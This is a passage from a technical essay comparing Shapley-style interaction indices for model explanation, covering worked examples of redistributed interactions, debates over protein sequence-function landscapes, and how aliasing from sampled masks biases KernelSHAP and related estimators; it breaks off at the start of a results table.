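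$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |S| \le 1, \\ |S| - p\binom{|S|}{2} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They argue that a sensible explanation should give each person a score of about 1 and each pair a score of about $-p$. The scores at order two are:

| Index | Single, $p = 0.1$ | Pair, $p = 0.1$ | Single, $p = 0.2$ | Pair, $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
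| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |

The Banzhaf interaction index in the last row averages each group's discrete derivative over all backgrounds with equal weight. Its pair scores match those of Faith-Banzhaf, but its single-feature scores stay the same when pairs are added to the explanation.

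Shapley-Taylor gives each individual a score of zero because one person alone earns nothing. It divides the full team's payoff of $11 - 55p$ equally among the 55 pairs, so each pair gets $0.2 - p$. This is positive at $p = 0.1$, although the only direct effect between two people in the formula is harmful. At $p = 0.2$ the full team earns nothing, so every score is zero and the surrogate predicts a payoff of 0 for all teams, while a team of five or six earns 3.

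Without the rule that a lone person earns nothing, the payoff would be a function of order two, and Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap would both return exactly 1 for each person and $-p$ for each pair. (Tsai and colleagues later say that the game has order two, but the two indices disagree in their own table, which rules this out.) The rule changes the output on only 11 of the 2,048 masks, yet it contributes to Möbius coefficients of every order from two to eleven. Removing each person's 1 would also take 2 away from every pair, so each pair's coefficient has to add 2 back. A team of three then loses 3 and regains 6, so its coefficient has to subtract the extra 3. The pattern continues with +4 and −5, up to −11 for the full team.

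How Faith-Shap handles the rule can be worked out by hand. Write the payoff as the order-two function minus $h$, where $h$ is 1 when exactly one person is present and 0 otherwise. The fit reproduces the order-two part exactly, so only $h$ needs approximating. Since $h$ is 0 for both the empty team and the full team, its order-two surrogate must have the form $z\,s(11-s)$ for a team of size $s$. The combined Shapley weight of all teams of size $s$ is proportional to $1/(s(11-s))$, and minimising the weighted error gives

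$$z = \frac{1}{\sum_{s=1}^{10} s(11-s)} = \frac{1}{220}.$$

This subtracts 1/22 from each person's score and adds 1/110 to each pair's. The exact Faith-Shap scores are therefore 21/22 for each person and $-p + 1/110$ for each pair, which round to the figures in the table. The surrogate is within 0.14 of the true payoff for every team of two or more, but it gives 0.95 for one person alone, where the true payoff is 0.

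In the second game, by contrast, members of a family can each manage a wind turbine, and the payoff per member grows with the size of the group, so the interaction between each pair should be positive. A special rule again applies when only one member takes part, this time in that member's favour. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair −0.29, while Faith-Shap gives +0.07.

Both games have an exception at size one, where Shapley-Taylor measures single features. They show that a few unusual masks can dominate Shapley-Taylor scores, but not how often this happens in real models. Whether 0.95 is a better score than 0 also depends on the question. Zero is what one person earns alone, while 0.95 is close to what a person adds to a larger team before subtracting the losses from failed cooperation.

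### The case for the fit

Tsai and colleagues consider the interaction distribution axiom less natural than the four axioms that carry over from the Shapley value. Faith-Shap needs no such fifth axiom, but it does require the scores to come from a weighted fit. It also relies less on the empty background than Shapley-Taylor does. Its top-order scores are averages of discrete derivatives that give most weight to backgrounds of medium size. With ten features and $k = 2$, backgrounds of four features have a combined weight of 0.15, while the empty background and the background of all eight other features have about 0.05 each. For Shapley-Taylor, the empty background alone has a weight of 0.2.

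Faith-Shap has the practical benefit of distinguishing some models that Shapley-Taylor cannot. For example, Shapley-Taylor gives the same scores to the three-feature majority function and a model that needs all three features. Faith-Shap gives the majority function 1/3 for each single feature and 0 for each pair, but gives the other model −1/6 for each single feature and 1/2 for each pair.

The fit also takes fewer model runs to estimate. On film reviews of 15 words, Tsai and colleagues needed 887 runs of a BERT model to bring the average squared error of the Faith-Shap pair scores below 0.001. Shapley-Taylor needed 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. Faith-Shap benefited from a regression that favours sparse solutions, while the other two relied on sampled orderings, so the difference is not entirely due to the indices.

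In one of these reviews, which contains the words "I have Never forgot this movie", the pair "Never" and "forgot" scored +0.818, while each word alone had a negative score. In another, "headache" and "instead" both had negative scores but their pair scored +0.396, which would mean that the two words together lower the prediction less than their separate scores add up to. Both pair scores plausibly reflect how the two words interact, but the scores alone can't confirm this, because an omitted positive three-way interaction also produces a positive pair score and negative single-word scores.

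### Scores with the wrong sign

A pure interaction of three features never lowers the output, whichever features are present. Faith-Shap nevertheless gives each of the three a negative score. Hammer and Holzman had noticed the same problem in the equal-weight fit. They approximated $x_1x_2x_3$ as a function of four variables, the fourth of which does nothing, and got

$$\tfrac{1}{8} - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3).$$

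The original function never decreases when a variable switches on, but the approximation does. The irrelevant fourth variable has a score of 0, so a ranking by single-feature scores puts it above the three that matter. The linear fit does not have this problem, because each of its coefficients is an average of non-negative effects and so cannot be negative. Hammer and Holzman concluded that the order-two fit is closer to the function than the linear one but preserves fewer of its properties.

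The negative scores make sense as parts of a sum. In the Faith-Shap surrogate of the triple, adding feature 1 when the other two are present changes the output by −1/6 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 5/6, close to the true change of 1. The −1/6 is misleading only if someone reads it alone as the effect of feature 1. But people usually do read feature scores separately, since a list of scores would otherwise be little easier to interpret than the function itself.

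Single-feature scores can also change sign when the explanation includes larger groups. With $c = 12$ in the three-way model, the Faith-Shap score of each feature is 5 at order one, −1 at order two and 1 at order three. In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) count this dependence on the chosen order as a disadvantage. They add that there is no known way to write the lower-order Faith-Shap scores as averages of discrete derivatives, so these scores lack the direct interpretation that the top-order ones have. They prefer to build explanations from the older Shapley interaction index, whose scores for a given group are the same at every order. They also prove that its pair scores solve a weighted least-squares problem. But their corrected single-feature scores still depend on the order, and in the example above they are also 5, −1 and 1.

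## Is a redistributed interaction an error or a summary?

Faith-Shap gives each pair a score of 1/2 when the model responds only to three features together. That score is correct under the index's definition, even though no two of the features have any effect without the third. Whether it misleads depends on what a reader concludes from it, and a reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model has pairwise interactions or only a three-way one.

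### Three games with the same explanation

Game A is the pure interaction of features 1, 2 and 3. Game B has no three-way interaction. In game B, each single feature has an effect of −1/6 and each pair has an effect of 1/2. At order two, Faith-Shap gives both games these effects as scores. Game B gets them because an order-two fit reproduces an order-two function exactly.

In game C, each single feature has an effect of +1/6, each pair −1/2 and the triple 2. Faith-Shap subtracts a sixth of the triple's effect from each single feature and adds half of it to each pair. The scores are again −1/6 for each single feature and 1/2 for each pair.

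| Features present | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| Two | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In game C, every score has the opposite sign to the effect it seems to describe. A feature on its own raises the output but scores −1/6, and two features on their own have a negative interaction but score +1/2.

A game with three features has eight outputs, but an order-two explanation has only seven numbers, including the constant. The three games differ only in the missing eighth number.

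The games do have something in common. The discrete derivative of the pair {1, 2} depends on whether feature 3 is present, but its average does not differ between the games:

| Background | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 3 absent | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Feature 3 present | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

So 1/2 is the correct average interaction between features 1 and 2 in all three games, but it correctly describes what they do without feature 3 only in game B. Running the model once with just two features present would distinguish the games, as would an explanation of order three.

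Shapley-Taylor has the same problem, since it cannot tell game A from the three-feature majority function.

### Three-way XOR

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that pair scores are unfit for describing how features cooperate. Their main example is three-way XOR, whose inputs are three random bits and whose output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. They mask a bit by replacing it with a random one and average the output. If even one of the three bits is random, the average is 1/2. If all three are kept, the output is the true answer $y$, which is 0 or 1. The value function is therefore

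$$v = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(y - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) x_1x_2x_3,$$

where $x_i$ marks whether bit $i$ is kept. XOR is a parity function of the input bits, but under this kind of masking it becomes a pure three-way interaction with a coefficient of +1/2 or −1/2.

Their theorem divides the indices into two groups. The "faithful" indices, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, return zero for every pair, which erases the interaction. The "projective" indices, including the older Shapley interaction index, return +1/4 or −1/4, which attributes a three-way effect to pairs.

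For Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, this is true only if the explanation may score triples. The closed forms for the two indices give:

| Index | Pair score, maximum order 2 | Pair score, maximum order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | ±1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | ±1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | ±1/4 | ±1/4 |

At maximum order three, the triple has its own score of ±1/2 and nothing needs redistributing. At maximum order two, Shapley-Taylor must give at least one pair a nonzero score, because its single-feature scores are zero here and efficiency requires all the scores to add up to ±1/2.

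In the theorem, the faithful indices return zero "at order two", where "order" could mean the size of the scored group or the maximum order of the explanation. The proof qualifies the result with "order ≥ 3", but the theorem specifies a high order only for k-SII (another name for the n-Shapley values). k-SII appears in both groups of indices, with zero pair scores at high order and ±1/4 at order two. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap change in the same way, so for these three indices the grouping depends on the maximum order.

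The result also depends on the random replacement bits. Suppose all three input bits are 1 and masking sets a bit to 0. The output then alternates between 0 and 1 as bits are unmasked, and each pair has a Möbius coefficient of −2. At maximum order two, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair −2/3 and Faith-Shap gives each pair 0. At maximum order three, both give each pair −2.

Aghilar and colleagues say the theorem shows an exact failure on the smallest XOR example and is "not a universal impossibility statement". They expect the same failure when all the Möbius coefficients below order three are zero, and say that other cases need separate analysis. They are less careful in their introduction, where they say that no scalar index can jointly encode the different kinds of cooperation.

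### The tests on trained networks

Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing pair scores with three numbers for each feature, based on how much adding the feature reduces the model's prediction error. *Uniqueness* is the smallest reduction in any context. *Redundancy* is the reduction from the feature alone minus the smallest reduction. *Synergy* is the largest reduction minus the reduction from the feature alone. In three-way XOR, each bit has a uniqueness and a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2.

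They trained small two-layer networks on three artificial datasets, with five random seeds each. One dataset was three-way XOR with a fourth, irrelevant bit. For each index, they divided the size of their own measures by the size of the pair score. The average ratio on XOR was 411.88 for Faith-Shap, 411.14 for the Shapley interaction index and 319.51 for Shapley-Taylor. On a dataset combining XOR with an AND of inputs, the ratios were between 102 and 111.

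These ratios do not match the theorem. With a synergy of 1/2 and a pair score of 1/4, the ratio should be 2, and with a pair score of zero it would have no finite value. Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index belong to opposite groups in the theorem, yet their ratios are almost identical. The closed forms predict nearly equal pair scores for these two indices at maximum order two.

The paper does not explain why the ratios are so large, but its p-value suggests that they include pairs with the irrelevant bit. The p-value of 9.31 × 10⁻¹⁰ is $2^{-30}$, the smallest that a one-sided test of this kind can give with 30 comparisons. Four features form six pairs, so five seeds give 30 comparisons if the pairs with the irrelevant bit are included. Those pairs have scores near zero, and dividing by them could greatly inflate the average. The figure of 411 is therefore weak evidence about how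 much of a real interaction the indices miss.

On the third dataset, which has eight continuous features with known roles, the new measures correlated at 0.98 with the true uniqueness of features and at 0.91 with the true synergy of pairs. Their correlations with true redundancy were only 0.19 for features and 0.26 for pairs.

Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy do not solve the problem of the three games either. Each bit has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2 in both the two-way and the three-way XOR, so these numbers show that a bit depends on others but not how many. The pair version of synergy takes the largest interaction between two features in any context, which is 1/2 for every pair in both XORs. It shows whether two features ever interact, but not whether they need a third.

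### Summaries of hyperparameter tuning

*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) offers a case for treating the scores as a summary. It explains the tuning of machine-learning systems, so the features are hyperparameters, the settings someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate. In the main version, keeping a feature means tuning that hyperparameter, and masking it means leaving it at its default. The output is the best validation performance that tuning the kept hyperparameters can reach.

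Wever and colleagues found many high-order Möbius coefficients in standard tuning benchmarks. They consider these hard to interpret, so they summarise them with order-two interaction scores and Shapley values. To check what this loses, they fitted explanations of increasing order and measured how well each reproduced the full value function. At order three, the R² was close to 1. This is good evidence that a short description can be accurate, but it supports order-three explanations more directly than the order-two graphs shown beside it.

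To test whether the scores are useful, they also tuned only the two hyperparameters with the highest Shapley values and compared the results with a selection by functional ANOVA, an older method that counts only each hyperparameter's pure effect. The Shapley selection led to better performance throughout the tuning runs. One of the comparisons used the same variance-based value function that they identify with functional ANOVA, so the advantage there plausibly comes from including shares of the interactions.

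Redistributing an interaction can help when choosing which hyperparameters to tune. Suppose tuning hyperparameters 1 and 2 together raises accuracy by 10 points, tuning either alone does nothing, and tuning hyperparameter 3 adds 2 points. If we can tune only two, choosing by pure effects (0, 0 and 2) selects hyperparameter 3 and one of the others, for a gain of 2 points. Choosing by Shapley values (5, 5 and 2) selects hyperparameters 1 and 2, for a gain of 10 points.

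Redistribution can also lead to a bad choice. If hyperparameters 1, 2 and 3 are worth 12 points only when all three are tuned, and hyperparameter 4 is worth 3 points alone, the Shapley values are 4, 4, 4 and 3. Tuning only the two hyperparameters with the highest Shapley values gains nothing. Shapley values divide the gain from tuning all four, so tuning a smaller set may not gain the sum of its values.

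In another experiment, Wever and colleagues built an optimiser that could not tune weight decay, the most important hyperparameter on that dataset. They then explained the difference between its results and the best known ones. The method gave weight decay a clearly negative score, correctly attributing the difference to it.

Wever and colleagues' reading of a pair score is harder to defend on the scores alone. For one language model, the initial learning rate and the optimiser's momentum had equal importance and a negative interaction. They conclude that tuning the momentum instead of the learning rate could have brought a similar improvement. The outputs from tuning each one without the other would test this directly.

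### Proteins with thousands of measured variants

Biologists can check low-order descriptions against many more measured combinations than anyone can obtain for a long prompt. They build variants of a protein with different combinations of mutations and measure a property of each, such as how tightly an antibody binds to a virus. If each site has two possible states, each variant corresponds to a mask, and the original protein corresponds to the empty mask.

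In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (2024), Park, Metzger and Thornton reanalysed 20 such datasets. Each dataset had between 32 and 160,000 possible variants, and the original experiments had measured at least 40% of them. Park and colleagues fitted the average effects of single states and pairs, then tested the predictions on variants left out of the fit. The median R² was 0.96 and the lowest was 0.92.

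These fits include an S-shaped function that accounts for the limited range of the measurements. Without it, the median R² for singles and pairs falls to 0.87. Order-two interaction indices have no such function, so 0.87 is the better comparison for them.

The measurements also show which variants the description gets wrong. Park and colleagues counted the variants whose measured value differed from the prediction by more than 20% of the full range. Six datasets had none, and in the others they made up between 0.02% and 2% of the variants. In a set of 65,536 protein variants, 2% would be about 1,300.

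In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) replied to a preprint of this work. The preprint used some of their datasets, in which they had reported important high-order interactions. They pointed out that least-squares fits of the same order make identical predictions whether one measures effects from the original protein or averages them over all variants. In their view, the two groups had found the same function and disagreed only about how to interpret its coefficients.

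Both groups illustrate their position with the same four outputs. Two mutations have no effect separately but together raise the measured property from 0 to 1. Relative to the original protein, each mutation has an effect of 0 and the pair has an effect of 1. A least-squares fit that includes only single effects gives each mutation 1/2 and the constant −1/4, and it explains 67% of the variance.

When two mutations have no effect alone and an effect of 1 together, the order-one Faith-Banzhaf explanation assigns 1/2 to each. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) argue in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* that such a fit is a biased estimate of the effects in the original protein, because the single terms absorb variation caused by the omitted pair. They are right that 1/2 is not the effect of adding one mutation to the original protein, which is 0. But it is the correct average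 effect of that mutation over variants with and without the other one.

Dupic and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the coefficients measured from the original protein depend on the order of the fit, and can be interpreted biochemically only if the model already includes most of the relevant interactions. They object to the averages because these change whenever someone adds a site to the dataset or holds one fixed.

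The groups also disagree about whether high-order interactions can be large while explaining little variance. Park and colleagues call this contradictory and attribute it to bias in the fitting. In one of their simulations, the true fifth-order effects were all zero, but a small amount of measurement noise made their estimates larger than all the lower-order effects.

Noise can have this effect when a fit includes every possible term, but the claim itself is not contradictory. For a pure interaction of five features, terms up to order four explain 30/31 of the variance over random masks, so the fifth-order term adds only 1/31, however large the coefficient is.

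For one antibody with 16 variable sites, Dupic and colleagues found that a fifth-order model predicted held-out variants best. Some fifth-order coefficients reached 0.5, with a reported standard error of about 0.005. Their formula understates the error because each of these coefficients adds and subtracts 32 measurements per background. The corrected error is about 0.03, still far too small to explain a coefficient of 0.5. The limited measurement range remains a possible explanation, and the two groups disagree about whether to correct for it when the measured property is a binding energy.

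### Sharing credit and claiming an interaction

Redistribution does no harm when the purpose is to divide a total among the features. Take an order-two explanation from Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap and split each pair score equally between its two members. In game A, Faith-Shap then gives each feature

$$-\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

and Shapley-Taylor gives $0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}) = \tfrac{1}{3}$. Games B and C also give 1/3.

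This agreement holds in general because the totals still satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, so each one is the feature's Shapley value. The two indices only divide that total differently between single features and pairs. Faith-Banzhaf totals are not generally Shapley values, because Faith-Banzhaf does not satisfy efficiency.

For both indices, a pair score at the top order is an average of discrete derivatives, so a nonzero exact score proves that the two features interact in at least one background. It does not prove that they interact without a third feature, or that the interaction has the same sign in every background. A score of zero does not rule out an interaction. Faith-Shap gives every pair in the three-feature majority function a score of zero, although any two features interact whether or not the third is present.

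If the estimate is accurate, the high score for "Never" and "forgot" therefore shows only that the two words interact in at least some masked versions of the film review. To claim that they form a unit of their own, one would have to compare the model's outputs with both words present, only "Never", only "forgot", and neither, then repeat the comparison with different surrounding words masked.

In *Higher-order interactions in ecology can be hidden in plain sight*, Calleja-Solanas, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2026) simulated a predator, its prey and a competitor of the prey, with added effects that depended on two species jointly. They then fitted a model with only pairwise effects to the populations. Its predictions correlated with the true populations at about 0.99, but it wrongly showed the competitor preying on the predator, although neither species had a direct pairwise effect on the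 other in the simulation. Calleja-Solanas and colleagues warn that such a model may fail if an intervention, such as removing a species, pushes the populations outside the range in which it was fitted.

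## How do omitted interactions enter coefficients fitted from a sample of masks?

The indices so far require running the model on every mask. With 30 features this takes over a billion runs, so in practice the scores come from a regression on a sample of masks. The choice of sample changes how much of each omitted interaction ends up in each score. Part of an interaction can even end up in the score of a feature that the interaction doesn't involve.

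### The alias matrix

Put the model's outputs on the chosen masks into a vector $y$. Let $X$ have one column for each term the explanation includes and $Z$ one column for each term it omits, with one row per mask in both. Then $y = X\beta + Z\gamma$ holds exactly, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the true coefficients. Fitting only $X$ by least squares, with the mask weights in a diagonal matrix $W$, gives

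$$\hat\beta = (X'WX)^{-1}X'Wy = \beta + A\gamma, \qquad A = (X'WX)^{-1}X'WZ.$$

Each column of $A$ is the result of fitting the included terms to a single omitted term. If the fit covers all masks with equal weights and the terms are pure interactions, the column for a triple holds its Faith-Banzhaf shares. This full-mask version of the matrix, $A_{\text{all}}$, is the misallocation. A sample of masks has a different $A$, and the difference is the aliasing:

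$$\hat\beta = \beta + A_{\text{all}}\gamma + (A - A_{\text{all}})\gamma.$$

In the Fourier basis with equal weights, $A_{\text{all}}$ is zero because parity functions are orthogonal over the full set of masks. Any contribution from omitted interactions to a fitted Fourier coefficient is therefore aliasing. Converting the fitted coefficients into scores for pure interactions reintroduces misallocation.

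The earlier fit for "never" and "fails" that left out the mask with only "fails" contains both misallocation and aliasing. The misallocation is half of the two words' interaction of 2.1.

| Word | Effect alone | Misallocation | Aliasing | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | −0.5 | +1.05 | −1.05 | −0.5 |
| "fails" | −0.7 | +1.05 | +1.05 | 1.4 |

The score of "never" equals its effect alone, but only because two errors of the same size cancel.

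Statisticians call $A$ the *alias matrix*. It depends on the masks and their weights but not on the model, so one can compute it before running the model. The size of the error still depends on $\gamma$, which nobody knows in advance. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025) points out that the only way to remove this dependence is to choose a design for which $A$ is zero.

### Half of the masks

The problem is much older than explainable AI. An experiment that tests every combination of treatments quickly becomes too large as treatments are added. In 1945 the statistician David Finney worked out how to run only a fraction of the combinations. In such a *fractional factorial design*, some effects are *aliased*, meaning that the data can't distinguish them from one another. George Box and K. B. Wilson gave the general matrix form of aliasing in 1951, in a paper on finding the best operating conditions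 for industrial processes.

Take four features and run the model only on the eight masks that keep an even number of them. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) uses the same design, with four variables in eight runs. On these masks the product $\chi_1\chi_2\chi_3\chi_4$ is always 1, so $\chi_1$ and $\chi_2\chi_3\chi_4$ have identical columns. Suppose the value function is

$$v = 0.1\,\chi_1 + 0.3\,\chi_2\chi_3\chi_4.$$

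| Masks | $\chi_1$ | $\chi_2\chi_3\chi_4$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: none, {2,3}, {2,4}, {3,4} | +1 | +1 | 0.4 |
| Even: {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, all four | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Odd: {2}, {3}, {4}, {2,3,4} | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Odd: {1}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} | −1 | +1 | 0.2 |

A first-order fit to the even masks gives a coefficient of 0.4 for feature 1 and zero for the others. It reproduces all eight outputs exactly, including the output for the unmasked input. But it predicts that removing feature 2 from the unmasked input changes nothing, while the true output goes from −0.4 to 0.2.

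The odd masks would have given feature 1 a coefficient of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. With both halves, averaging 0.4 and −0.2 gives the true coefficient of 0.1, and half their difference gives the interaction's 0.3.

The other terms are aliased too. Each single-feature term shares its column with the triple of the other three features, and each pair shares its column with the opposite pair, so {1,2} is indistinguishable from {3,4}. No single-feature term is aliased with a pair. *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) notes that such a design can answer questions about single effects even though it cannot identify a model with all the pairs. But in a smaller design in *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019), with three factors in four runs, each single effect has the same column as the interaction of the other two factors.

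Experimenters choose the fraction so that the effects they care about share columns with effects they believe to be negligible. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) connects this practice to explanation methods, which also evaluate only a few of the possible combinations. It notes that in traditional experiments, scientific knowledge about which factors are unrelated often guides the choice. Someone explaining a neural network's output seldom has such knowledge.

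Standard errors do not reflect the bias from aliasing either. In a simulation in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026), an estimator that omitted an aliased effect of 0.5 was off by 0.502 on average. Its estimated variance was, if anything, slightly too large, but its confidence intervals were centered on biased estimates and contained the true value only 0.5% of the time.

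### Random masks

Explanation methods usually draw their masks at random. This turns a large error in a few coefficients into a smaller one in all of them. Suppose each of $m$ masks $M_1, \dots, M_m$ keeps every feature with probability 1/2. The simplest estimate of a Fourier coefficient averages the output times the parity function over the sample, writing $\chi_S(M)$ for $(-1)^{|S \cap M|}$:

$$\hat F(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \chi_S(M_j)\,v(M_j) = F(S) + \sum_{T \ne S} r_T\,F(T), \qquad r_T = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \chi_S(M_j)\,\chi_T(M_j).$$

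Each product inside $r_T$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so $r_T$ has mean 0 and variance $1/m$. The weights of different terms are also uncorrelated, and the variances simply add up. Least squares does slightly better than averaging, because it accounts for the other terms in the fit. Only the omitted ones remain:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat F(S)\big) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{T\ \text{omitted}} F(T)^2.$$

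The sum on the right is the *omitted energy*, the part of the output's variance that the included terms cannot explain. The approximation requires the number of masks $m$ to be much larger than the number of fitted coefficients $p$. Otherwise, dividing by $m - p$ is more accurate.

If the value function above belonged to an input with many more features, 100 random masks would estimate the coefficient of 0.1 with a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{100} = 0.03$, whereas the even masks added the full 0.3 to the estimate.

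On HotpotQA, first- and second-order fits reached faithfulness of 0.38 and 0.63. If these figures held for one input of 15 sentences, with its output scaled to a variance of 1, a first-order fit would omit 0.62 of the variance. With 500 masks, each coefficient would then have a standard error of about 0.035, while a typical single-sentence coefficient would be $\sqrt{0.38/15} \approx 0.16$. In the second-order fit, 105 pairs would share the additional 0.25, so a typical pair coefficient would be about 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.03. The same 500 masks would therefore give fairly good estimates for single sentences and poor estimates for most pairs. A few large pair coefficients would still stand out if the rest were close to zero.

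The error from aliasing resembles measurement noise, but rerunning the model on the same masks doesn't reduce it. A deterministic model gives the same outputs and exactly the same error each time. If the outputs vary from run to run, repetition averages out that variation but leaves the aliasing, which changes only when the masks do.

The residuals are more useful with random masks than with the even masks, which left them all at zero in the four-feature example. With random masks and enough spare runs, the size of the residuals indicates how much energy the fit omitted, and therefore roughly how large the errors are.

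### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP runs the order-one Faith-Shap fit on a sample of masks, so every interaction, including pairs, belongs to the omitted matrix $Z$. Because the masks are only a sample, an interaction can affect any feature's score, whereas a fit over all masks would assign it only to its own members.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, worked out the size of this error for $m$ masks drawn independently with probabilities proportional to the Shapley weights. For large $m$ it is approximately normal with covariance

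$$\frac{1}{m}\,J^{-1} I J^{-1}, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}[zz'], \quad I = \mathbb{E}[r^2 zz'],$$

where $z$ is a mask's row in the regression after substituting in the efficiency constraint, and $r$ is the amount by which the exact Shapley values mispredict the output on that mask. As with the Fourier coefficients, the variance is proportional to the squared misfit and falls as $1/m$. If the value function has no interactions, $r$ is zero everywhere and the estimates are exact as soon as the regression has a unique solution.

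Mayer and Wüthrich checked the formula on a function of four features, repeating the estimation 1,000 times for each sample size from 256 to 65,536. The formula predicted the spread of the estimates accurately even at 256. Four features have only 14 masks between the empty and the full one, so running the model once on each with the correct weights would have given the exact answer. Almost every sample must have contained all 14, but the estimates still varied because some masks came up more often than others by chance, which changes $W$ and therefore $A$.

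### Masks in complementary pairs

*Paired sampling* adds the complement of every mask it draws. Taking the complement flips the sign of every $\chi_i$. A Fourier term of order $k$ contains a product of $k$ of these factors, so it changes sign only when $k$ is odd.

In the regression, the product of the columns for feature 1 and the pair {2,3} has opposite signs on a mask and its complement, so the two contributions to $X'WZ$ cancel. For feature 1 and the triple {2,3,4}, both columns change sign, so their product is the same on both masks and the contributions do not cancel. The even masks of the four-feature example form four complementary pairs, and they aliased feature 1 with the triple completely. Statisticians call a design made of such pairs a *foldover*.

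No information about the Shapley values gets lost in the process. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, show that these values depend only on the odd part of the value function, $(v(S) - v(N \setminus S))/2$. In terms of Fourier coefficients,

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\; |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

For the pure interaction of three features, whose single and triple coefficients are all −1/8, this gives $-2(-1/8 - 1/24) = 1/3$, the correct value.

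Pairing removes the aliasing of pairs but not their misallocation. The pure interaction of two features is

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14\,(1 - \chi_1 - \chi_2 + \chi_1\chi_2),$$

and only its last term is pairwise in the Fourier sense. The two single-feature terms remain and give each feature its Shapley share of 1/2.

Paired KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values if the value function has no interactions above order two. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that $n-1$ linearly independent masks and their complements are enough. With 20 features, this takes 40 model runs, including the empty and full masks, instead of about a million to evaluate every mask.

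In one of their examples, features 1 and 2 interact only with each other, while features 3, 4 and 5 enter through an exponential function that creates a three-way interaction. The exact Shapley value of feature 1 is −0.8153, but paired KernelSHAP with 100 random draws gave −0.8593. A Shapley value contains no share of an interaction among other features, so the difference of 0.044 is entirely aliasing.

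Sampling random orderings avoids this leak. When Mayer and Wüthrich added the features one at a time in a single ordering and its reverse, they got the exact scores for features 1 and 2. Adding feature 1 changes the output by an amount that does not depend on features 3 to 5, so their terms cancel in the difference between the two outputs. The scores for features 3 to 5 were still wrong. In an example with ten features, sampling orderings was more accurate than KernelSHAP for the same number of draws. But each ordering and its reverse together take up to 20 model runs, and KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of runs.

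Single-feature scores in an order-two explanation do not get the same protection from pairing as Shapley values. The Faith-Banzhaf score of feature $i$, for instance, is

$$e(\{i\}) = -2F(\{i\}) - 2\sum_{j \ne i} F(\{i,j\}),$$

which combines odd and even terms. Paired masks keep triples out of the estimated pair coefficients but let four-way terms in, and the error then passes into the single-feature score.

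### The price of pairing

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the error variance in large samples, but they compare $m$ masks with $m$ pairs, and each pair requires two model runs. For the same number of runs, pairing halves the number of independent observations. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore caution that pairing does not always help.

The variance result for random masks suggests when it does. Split the omitted energy of a first-order fit into an even part $E_{\text{even}}$, mostly from pairs, and an odd part $E_{\text{odd}}$, mostly from triples. With $m$ runs, the error variance of a single-feature coefficient is roughly

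$$\frac{E_{\text{even}} + E_{\text{odd}}}{m} \ \text{ without pairing}, \qquad \frac{2E_{\text{odd}}}{m} \ \text{ with pairing}.$$

Pairing pays off when the even part is larger. That is likely in most applications, since the even part includes the pairs.

The alternative is to include the pairs in the regression. *PolySHAP* fits chosen interactions along with the single features, then divides each fitted interaction equally among its members to get Shapley values. Over all masks, the result is exact whichever interactions the fit includes, because projecting a point onto a plane and then onto a line in that plane gives the same result as projecting it directly onto the line. Here, the line represents the linear fit and the plane represents the fit with interactions. Adding interactions therefore changes only the aliasing, not the Shapley values being estimated.

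The *PolySHAP* theorem mentioned at the start shows that, under paired sampling, adding pairwise interaction terms leaves the Shapley estimates unchanged, provided there are enough masks to determine the second-order fit. With 100 features, that takes at least 5,050 masks, whereas KernelSHAP can start with 101. *PolySHAP* also conjectured that paired fits of orders three and four give the same Shapley estimates, and likewise for every odd order and the next even one. Fumagalli and colleagues have since proved this.

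### Measured errors

*PolySHAP* compares these estimators on 15 explanation tasks for which the exact Shapley values are known. The table gives mean squared errors, in millionths, for four of the tasks. Their outputs have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

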